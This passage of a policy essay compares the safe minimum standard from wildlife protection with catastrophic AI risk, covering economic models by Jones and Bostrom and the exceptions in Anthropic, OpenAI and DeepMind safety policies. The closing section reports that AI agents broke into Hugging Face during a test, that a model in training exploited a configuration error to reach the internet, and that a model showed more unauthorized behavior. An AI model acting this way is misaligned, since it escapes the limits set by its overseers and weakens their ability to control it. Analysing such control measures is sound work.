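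It also matters whether the official who wants the exemption is the one who decides if the test has been met. The Bureau of Land Management had to persuade five people outside the Bureau, and it succeeded for fewer than a third of its sales. Hegseth could decide on his own that the test was met. The order that followed covered a whole industry and, by Earthjustice's count, could affect at least 20 endangered and threatened species. An applicant for a single dam has to explain why that dam cannot be moved or changed, but nobody can explain this for every well in the Gulf at once.

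A narrow exception can go unused because people have found an easier way to get a project approved. Members of Congress who wanted the Tellico Dam sought an exemption from the committee, were refused, and then changed the law. The national-security clause was available from 1978, but officials had little reason to use it while consultation let nearly every project through. Now that one defense secretary has used it, others may follow. The Congressional Research Service asks whether officials could also use the clause for drilling in other regions, for fishing, or for water deliveries that they consider a security concern.

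Supporters of escape clauses sometimes argue that they protect a strict rule by relieving the pressure to repeal it. The events of 1978 partly support this, since Congress created the committee and left section 7 in force for nearly every other project. But the committee relieved that pressure only where it could offer the project's backers something. At Grayrocks, it let the power companies have their dam, with a trust fund to protect the cranes. At Tellico, it refused an exemption, and Congress exempted the dam itself eight months later.

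## Does the reasoning behind the standard carry over to catastrophic AI outcomes?

Congress and the European Union wrote their exceptions for rivers, forests and wildlife. A search of the literature found no work that applies the safe minimum standard to AI, although several proposals share part of its reasoning. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to argue for regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Like Ciriacy-Wantrup, Sunstein wants governments to choose the cheapest effective methods. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes requiring AI developers to prove that their activities keep risks below an acceptable level, which would put the burden of proof where Seidl and Tisdell want it. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues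 call the risk intolerable, whereas Bishop's exception was for intolerable costs.

The standard made sense for the condor because of five assumptions, and AI fits some of them much better than others.

| Assumption | The condor's valley | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Something irreplaceable is at stake | A species | Human survival, or human control of the future |
| There is a critical zone | Other species have collapsed, so biologists can guess where it is | No earlier collapse to learn from |
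| People can state the standard | Keep drilling away from the nests | Require certain safeguards at a given level of capability |
| Meeting it costs little | Less than $3 million a year | Somewhere between modest spending and most of the benefits of the technology |
| One authority can impose it | The government owns the land | Many companies and several governments are involved |

### Irreversible losses and missing odds

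Human extinction would be as irreversible as the condor's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that humanity could not learn from the mistake and build better safeguards. By contrast, a country that loses one fishery can manage the next one more carefully.

Loss of human control is harder to classify because people might recover from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it would end in permanent loss. If AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one catastrophe in five would be permanent, the chance of permanent loss is 2 percent. A safeguard that prevents half of the recoverable catastrophes and a quarter of the permanent ones reduces that chance to 1.5 percent. It also raises the share of the remaining catastrophes that would be permanent from 20 to 27 percent, so that share alone would make the safeguard look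 harmful.

The same work warns that a society's failure to recover by some arbitrary date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. The abandoned farmland Ciriacy-Wantrup described came back into use when crop prices rose. But his idea of economic irreversibility also applies to AI. A country that relied on AI systems to run its power grid, banks and hospitals might be physically able to switch them off, but never willing to bear the cost. It could lose control in this sense well before the loss became physically irreversible.

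The odds of an AI catastrophe are also unknown, at least in Knight's sense. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. According to *Affirmative safety*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at about 10 to 25 percent in 2023. These are informed opinions with no record of past cases behind them. An analyst can still calculate with them, and Jones's models show how far the answer depends on them.

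### Where the danger begins

A manager can look for a lake's critical zone by counting the fish and studying other lakes where the stock collapsed. There has been no AI catastrophe of this kind to study, and capability is not a single quantity that can be counted, since a system may be excellent at chemistry and poor at planning.

The main economic models of AI risk don't include a critical zone. In one of Jones's models, the danger begins as soon as people use advanced AI and stays the same every year. In another, the whole risk arrives when society adopts the technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also assumes a single launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), though he acknowledges that the real process may be gradual. These assumptions keep the mathematics simple, but they leave out any threshold that a government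 could stay safely below.

In Margolis and Nævdal's lake model, a fixed floor is the best policy only if the danger rises steeply as soon as the lake crosses the threshold. Evidence on AI capabilities gives some reason to expect large steps. Jones mentions a test of doctoral-level science questions on which specialists score around 70 percent. An OpenAI model scored 78 percent in 2024, and its successor scored 87.7 percent a few months later. Newer models have done better still.

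Large steps weaken the argument that some risk is acceptable because risk rises slowly just past the threshold. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe grows with the square of the distance past the threshold, so that one unit adds 0.01 percent and ten units add 1 percent. A regulator who can move one unit at a time takes little risk with the first step. But if each new generation of models moves society ten units, the first step adds a 1 percent yearly risk.

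Developers can make the steps smaller by giving a new model to a few users first, or by limiting what it can do. Bostrom expects researchers to probe a new system while slowly increasing its capabilities. He also warns that a badly designed pause could make the steps larger. If hardware and algorithms keep improving while a ban holds back the systems, lifting the ban could release several years of progress at once.

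Test scores measure what an AI system can do, and estimating the chance of a catastrophe from them is a matter of judgment. Capabilities have risen quickly, which is good evidence that society could pass a threshold before noticing it. It is still unknown whether the danger rises steeply just beyond that point. A regulator who thinks existing systems may already have passed it has more reason to stop development, because further progress is then more likely to add to an existing danger.

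### Safeguards instead of a number

Ciriacy-Wantrup preferred standards that specify practices over ones that specify quantities, and this approach suits AI well. Just as an inspector can check a hillside for terraces, officials could check whether a company protects a powerful model against theft, tests it for dangerous abilities and can shut it down, without knowing exactly which level of capability would be catastrophic. Several AI companies have adopted rules of this type, which tie safeguards to capability.

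Farmers, however, knew from experience that terraces reduce erosion, whereas no one has comparable experience with safeguards on systems more capable than any yet built. Bostrom thinks that allowing advanced AI only when it meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that officials would struggle to write sensible criteria precisely enough. He also fears "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms while the danger remains.

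Safety tests would be good at catching the worst systems but would not reliably distinguish between lower levels of risk. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk of catastrophe. A system with a 10 percent risk passes five tests in a row 59 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk does so 33 percent of the time, so an official who sees five passes can't tell which of the two she has. A system with an 80 percent risk passes all five only about once in 3,000 attempts.

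Testing doesn't always make the launch safer in this model either. In one scenario it lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another it raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because the decision-maker launches about two years earlier after seeing good results. Bostrom counts this as an improvement, since the benefits arrive sooner. Under a safe minimum standard, the higher risk would count as a failure unless the cost of waiting had been intolerable.

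### How much are the gains worth?

Bishop could call the condor's protection cheap because the forgone oil was worth only a few million dollars a year. The gains from AI could be far larger, but people do not yet have them, and a society that went without them would keep its present income and most of its ordinary growth.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction such gains could justify. A journal published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* in 2024. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by a rate g each year, and each year of using it brings a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

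δ × v(c) < g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for people who consume c. Americans' choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 each, so Jones sets v at 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth and the yearly risk is 1 percent, the expected loss from another year is 6 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so society should go on. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and society should never start.

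Jones says he made up both risk figures. An expert would have trouble telling a 1 percent yearly risk from a 2 percent one, yet the choice between using the technology and stopping immediately depends on which is correct. This supports the standard's advocates, who doubt that cost-benefit analysis can guide such choices.

As people get richer, an extra dollar adds less to their well-being, and v(c) rises until the gamble is no longer worthwhile. How quickly this happens depends on risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With a yearly risk of 1 percent and γ at 1, Jones found that society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are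 57 percent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 percent.

Income has a similar effect. With γ at 2, v is 2.5 for a person with half the average American consumption and 13 for one with twice the average. The poorer person would accept a 2 percent yearly risk, at least for a while, and the richer one would refuse even 1 percent. So Hampicke's question of whose costs must be intolerable matters here too. A limit chosen by comfortable people would deny others a gamble they might reasonably want to take.

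In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk that a society should accept.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
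| 10 percent growth, and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption, and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| Unlimited consumption, with more weight on the future | 91.0% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate, with more weight on the future | 99.2% | 91.2% | 91.0% |

Jones's measure of well-being implies that people should refuse unlimited wealth at a 10 percent risk of death when γ is 2. The measure is then 0 for the dead and 6 for an average American, and it can never exceed 7, even with unlimited consumption. If people would otherwise stay at 6, they should accept a risk of up to one in seven, or about 14 percent, to reach 7. But ordinary growth would bring them half of that gain anyway, after discounting later years, so the limit falls to about 7 percent.

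On this view, a rich society loses rather little by giving up even enormous wealth, which fits the standard. The third row is much less favorable to the standard. Longer lives don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does, and Jones points out that they are in the same units as the risk of extinction, since both concern the chance of dying. If AI halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy to 200 years, a society with γ at 2 should accept a 29 percent risk of extinction.

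Jones's planner adds up well-being across everyone who will ever live. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the highest extinction risk this planner would accept. If AI brings only wealth, the limit falls toward zero, because extinction would end a very long future. If AI also lengthens lives, the limit rises to about 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. Few people would accept a risk that high on these grounds, which is a reason to doubt this sum as a guide to policy.

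These high limits also assume that society must choose between AI now and no AI ever. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk has fallen. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds safety progress during a pause. His original code contained an error, and in August 2025 he reported that pauses are worthwhile in some cases once it is corrected. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the extinction risk is worse, and anyone who does should accept less risk than the table shows.

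### Paying for safety without stopping

A government can reduce the risks of AI without giving it up. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumed that companies will develop AI anyway and asked how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual output per person.

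In his main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, a society should spend 15.8 percent of its output every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the society should spend 8.3 percent.

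The main case counts only people alive today. Adding an equal number of future people raises the figure from 15.8 to 29.5 percent, but the case for spending doesn't depend on them. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more effort to prevent catastrophes, even without counting future people. They think relying on future people goes too far for a democratic government, because it would justify reducing the risk even at extreme cost to the present generation.

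Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, still counting only people alive today. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output. In about two-thirds of the runs, it was at least 1 percent, the limit officials set for protecting the Colorado River fish. In a third of the runs, it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the money could do little about it.

The weak point is the assumed effect of the spending, since nobody knows how much safety a trillion dollars would buy. A shortage of qualified researchers would also limit useful spending at first. Jones's percentages are estimates of what reducing the risk is worth, and adequate safeguards might cost much less. His estimates do suggest that a standard requiring safeguards could be expensive compared with protecting the condor and still be easily worth the cost. The same can't be assumed of a standard that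 stopped AI altogether, because its cost would include losing the medical gains in Jones's table.

### The people who die during a delay

Leaving the oil under the valley cost little partly because the oil would still be there in fifty years, but many of the people whom advanced AI might help would die during a delay that long. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

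In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. If medicine adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent, so the 97 percent figure comes almost entirely from the assumption about medicine. In the PDF of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the forum version, he wrote only that this was "plausible", which describes the evidence better.

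He then allows the launch to wait while researchers make the system safer. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The table gives some results.

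| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% of what remains | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% of what remains | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |

In the case with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers the risk of the launch by about two percentage points. In that year 2.5 percent of people die before they can benefit, but the launch had a one in five chance of killing them anyway, so the expected loss is also about two points. The gain and the loss nearly balance, so the best choice is to launch after eight months, when the chance of killing everyone is 18.6 percent.

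Bostrom's model uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which is much too high for short delays. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into an equal chance of dying every year, but most deaths come in old age. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 percent of the world's 8.2 billion. With that rate in the formula, the best wait in the same case rises from eight months to about eleven years, and the launch risk falls to 6 percent. The exact wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

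When Bostrom discounts future years at 3 percent, the wait in this case rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it becomes best to launch immediately. In his more detailed model, safety work goes fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. The best policy in that model is usually to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. That advice depends on his assumption that the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year in the first months, a figure that nobody has measured.

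Medical progress from other sources would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom says that if people became confident of a 90 percent drop in age-related decline within five years, launching in 50 years might make sense. He doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, but weaker or more specialized AI might well contribute to it.

All these models count only people alive today. A death during the delay is an irreversible loss to the person who dies, but humanity can still build the technology in the next generation. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if future people count equally, even very long delays could in theory be best, provided they reduced existential risk. This doesn't contradict Jones's 91 percent, because Jones compared AI now with no AI ever. When society can wait and still get the benefits, counting future people favors waiting.

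In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the view counting only existing people is correct, or that he endorses it overall. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favoring speed and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His judgment is easy to share if one cares about anything beyond the lives of people alive today, such as the survival of humanity, which the paper's model deliberately leaves out.

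Even with those limits, Bostrom's work shows how the AI case differs from that of the condor's valley. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop could treat protection as reversible and destruction as irreversible. With AI, delaying and going ahead both cause irreversible harm, although the harms differ in size and in who bears them. Delay harms the old and the sick most, and a person with a year to live may reasonably see no difference between a ten-year pause and a permanent ban.

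### When others can go ahead

The owner of the condor's valley could protect it by refusing a lease, but no single company or government can prevent an AI catastrophe by holding back. If one developer stops and its rivals build the same system with the same flaws, the world is in as much danger as before, and the developer has given up its share of the gains. A fishing crew that leaves fish for other boats to catch has the same problem.

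Rivals may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. If so, making AI safer might persuade some rivals to launch earlier. A safeguard that halves the risk at any given date would then reduce total risk by less than half, and perhaps not at all.

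Bostrom thinks the best kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says the leaders are only a few months ahead, which limits how much a pause like this can reduce the risk. In the table above, even a risk that halves every year would fall by less than a sixth in three months.

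A government could impose a longer pause on every company in its territory. The work might then move to another country, or to the military if the rule exempted national security. The Gulf drilling case shows how broad a national security exemption can become, and one for military AI could cover the most dangerous systems.

An international agreement would come closest to the single authority that the standard assumes, but it would need inspectors, and Bostrom worries that strong enforcement could become oppressive or make the ban permanent. He sees more hope in limited agreements. If American and Chinese projects were both close to building dangerous systems and neither was ahead, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centers were idle. A fixed period would also limit the deaths that a delay causes, though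 each country would have to trust that the other wasn't running a hidden center.

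## What exceptions do existing AI safety commitments contain?

Governments have not agreed to any such suspension. AI's closest equivalents to a safe minimum standard are policies companies wrote for themselves and a few codes they signed. In most, a company promises to have certain safeguards ready before it trains or releases a model with certain dangerous abilities. Bishop would have suspended such a promise when keeping it cost society too much, whereas several AI companies reserve the right to relax theirs when a competitor takes too little care.

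### How Anthropic's pledge changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. More capable models needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. The company promised to pause training or delay new models whenever its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

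Anthropic also left a margin for error, as Ciriacy-Wantrup had. It would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold. This measure also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which it became dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would then face the next before it became dangerous.

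The 2023 policy did make an exception for "a situation of extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. It would consult governments and make its case to the public as far as possible. This is close to Bishop's exception, because keeping the standard in such an emergency would cost society far too much. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected a weaker excuse, writing that even if other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

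By May 2025, another footnote allowed roughly what the earlier one had ruled out. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, posing a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was therefore already conditional, but this was easy to miss because the main text still required staff to pause training if safeguards were late and, in the worst case, to delete the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

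The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* moved the exception from a footnote to the center. Anthropic now publishes one list of safeguards that it plans to adopt itself and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. In the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry list "unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but only for models it calls highly capable, which are roughly those that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that have doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that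 every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company is careless. Bostrom thought the leaders were only a few months ahead of their competitors, so this may well be the usual case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't promise to.

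Anthropic's policy also shifts the burden of proof. The safe minimum standard favors protection when evidence is missing, whereas Anthropic's policy lets a company that knows little about its rivals go ahead, because it has neither clear evidence of a lead nor strong evidence that the rivals are safe.

Anthropic's fallback rule is a kind of cost-benefit analysis. Every three to six months, the company must publish a report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Its chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up, must also approve it. Unlike an agency seeking an exemption from the Endangered Species Committee, Anthropic has to persuade only its own directors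 and trustees.

### Does a careless rival change what a company should do?

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes how the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Wildlife officials may have had a similar reason to avoid finding that a project threatened a species.

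The incentive mattered more as the findings became harder to make. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It also said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained the threshold.

Critics replied that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on its rivals, it could have said so in 2023. The 2023 footnote supports them, since Anthropic considered that excuse and rejected it. A company can honestly change its mind, and a government may find a weaker promise more useful if the company will actually keep it. But anyone who relied on the earlier pledge now needs another way to get a pause.

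How much risk a company adds also depends on the type of danger. Suppose a rival's model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's would have a 1 percent chance. If the danger is that terrorists will use a model to make a weapon, Anthropic adds almost no risk, because terrorists who already have the rival's model gain little from another one.

Either model could escape human control on its own, so the combined risk of that happening is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or 5.95 percent. Anthropic adds 0.95 percentage points, almost the full 1 point it would add if the rival did not exist. The reasoning in the 2025 footnote therefore suits misuse better than loss of control. Anthropic's 2026 argument is broader because it also counts the safety research that a leading company can do, but nobody has measured how much that research reduces the risk.

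Every company can use the argument at the same time. If five companies each create an independent 1 percent risk, the total risk is 4.9 percent. Each can truthfully say that the risk would still be 3.9 percent if it alone stopped.

### OpenAI, Google and the public codes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, the company does not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends what to require, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

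When OpenAI announced the current version of its Preparedness Framework, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

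These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote. The condition on overall risk would rule out most adjustments if the danger is loss of control, because a second uncontrolled model adds nearly all of its own risk to the total. But OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. And if a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could easily keep its own more protective.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, calls the framework not "much of a commitment" and objects that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The word "sufficiently" leaves the company a lot of room. In 2026, OpenAI added a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new document covers loss of control,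 including the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

Google DeepMind put a similar exception into the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It set no conditions like OpenAI's, though it aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious, unaddressed risk to public safety.

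An earlier promise, made by 16 companies including these three at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, had no such exception. The companies promised to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below that point. Read literally, this gives strict priority to avoiding intolerable risk. But the promise was voluntary, and each company set its own threshold. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that the policy helped it keep the Seoul promise. It now says it may proceed despite a high overall risk if rivals would create that risk anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of that promise.

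The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) covers models that people can use for many different tasks. A company that signs the code agrees to develop and release its most advanced models only if it finds the models' large-scale risks acceptable. The company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, but must report them and its findings to the EU's AI Office. Signing is optional, but the duties the code explains are law, so a company can't escape them by withdrawing.

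The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. A company that finds it too burdensome can therefore stop complying without needing an exception.

| Commitment | What the company promises | What triggers an exception | Who decides | What then applies | Who is told |
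|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if safeguards are late | A reckless actor makes a global catastrophe imminent | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Much looser restrictions | The public, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Pause if safeguards are late | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Lower safeguards, and a campaign for regulation | The public and the US government |
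| Anthropic, 2026 | Delay highly capable models until risk is contained | No clear lead, and no strong evidence that rivals are safe | Chief executive and policy officer, sometimes also the board and trust | Risks weighed against benefits | The public, through regular reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards before release, and during development at the Critical level | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, with board oversight | Safeguards still stronger than the rival's | The public |
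| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Safeguards at set levels of capability | Other developers don't adopt similar ones | Google | No stated minimum | Governments, if the danger to the public is serious |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No development or release if risk stays above a threshold | None, but companies set the threshold | Each company | Not applicable | The public, with some details withheld |
| EU code, 2025 | Proceed only if risks are acceptable | None for cost, but companies define "acceptable" | Each company, under EU supervision | Not applicable | The EU's AI Office |
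| White House accord, 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors | None needed, since it is voluntary | Each company | Nothing enforceable | The auditors |

None of these exceptions has a cost limit like Bishop's K. Even Anthropic's 2023 emergency clause describes a situation, not an amount. A rival's conduct matters because it can make a company's restraint useless, not because the restraint is too expensive. A safeguard that still works would not meet OpenAI's test for an adjustment, even if it cost the company half its revenue. OpenAI could instead change the policy, as all of these companies can. Anthropic's board can amend its policy after consulting the trust, as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

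### Proposals that make no exception for cost

Some scientists and campaigners want governments to set limits that no company can adjust. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced bans on certain uses of AI.

Red lines for AI can contain exceptions. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This rule would forbid a system from escaping on its own but permit a company to let its models redesign themselves if an employee approved. Whether it restrains anyone depends on who can give that approval, which the short statement of the rule doesn't specify.

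The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has a much more demanding exception. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The cost of waiting could influence the public's view, but the ban would remain without the scientific consensus.

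In the terms used for the condor's valley, the ban is a strict priority with a limited scope. It would apply only to superintelligence, so people would give up far less than if they abandoned AI altogether. They could keep the benefits of existing AI and probably of much that is still to come. The ban would still delay any medical gains that only superintelligence could bring, so Bostrom's objection about people who die waiting applies fully. Supporters also have to say how much agreement counts as broad. If a tenth of the experts never accept that the technology is safe, a strict reading could make the temporary ban permanent.

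### What developers gave up in 2026

The companies' conduct gives some evidence of how much restraint they will accept. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios, the main pause lasted two weeks and affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

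OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical rating calls for stronger safeguards but does not forbid release. OpenAI therefore gave up selling one dangerous function and kept the rest of the product. This follows Ciriacy-Wantrup's principle of using the cheapest method, provided that the refusals hold up against attempts to get around them.

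Later that month, a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* dates this to September 2, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) gives September 20, which fits OpenAI's announcements better. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on October 1, so the second pause lasted less than two weeks.

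OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, seven weeks after the announcement, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

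These delays lasted weeks, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout. They show that a leading company will voluntarily accept a short delay, even though its policy lets it cite careless rivals as a reason not to. They provide little evidence about whether it would accept a year's delay, just as Bishop's condor figures did not determine K.

The decision to cut models off from the internet is a better test because it imposes an open-ended burden. InfoCom reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier warned that disconnecting the data centers would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's method seems much less burdensome than the one he described, and the company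 was not acting entirely alone, since Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier.

OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model that misbehaves. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that can halt any research task within 35 seconds. If the system fails, it blocks every model it controls until engineers repair it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow releases. OpenAI still reviews its own evidence, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the decisions.

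OpenAI and Anthropic may soon face a more expensive choice. On November 24, Exame relayed an Axios report based on interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at the two companies. Employees said that the companies' unreleased models were better than any public system at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control in internal tests. The options under discussion included never releasing some of these models and halting the training of more advanced ones. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Like the superintelligence statement, his proposal makes lifting the limit depend on evidence of safety, not on how much the limit costs.

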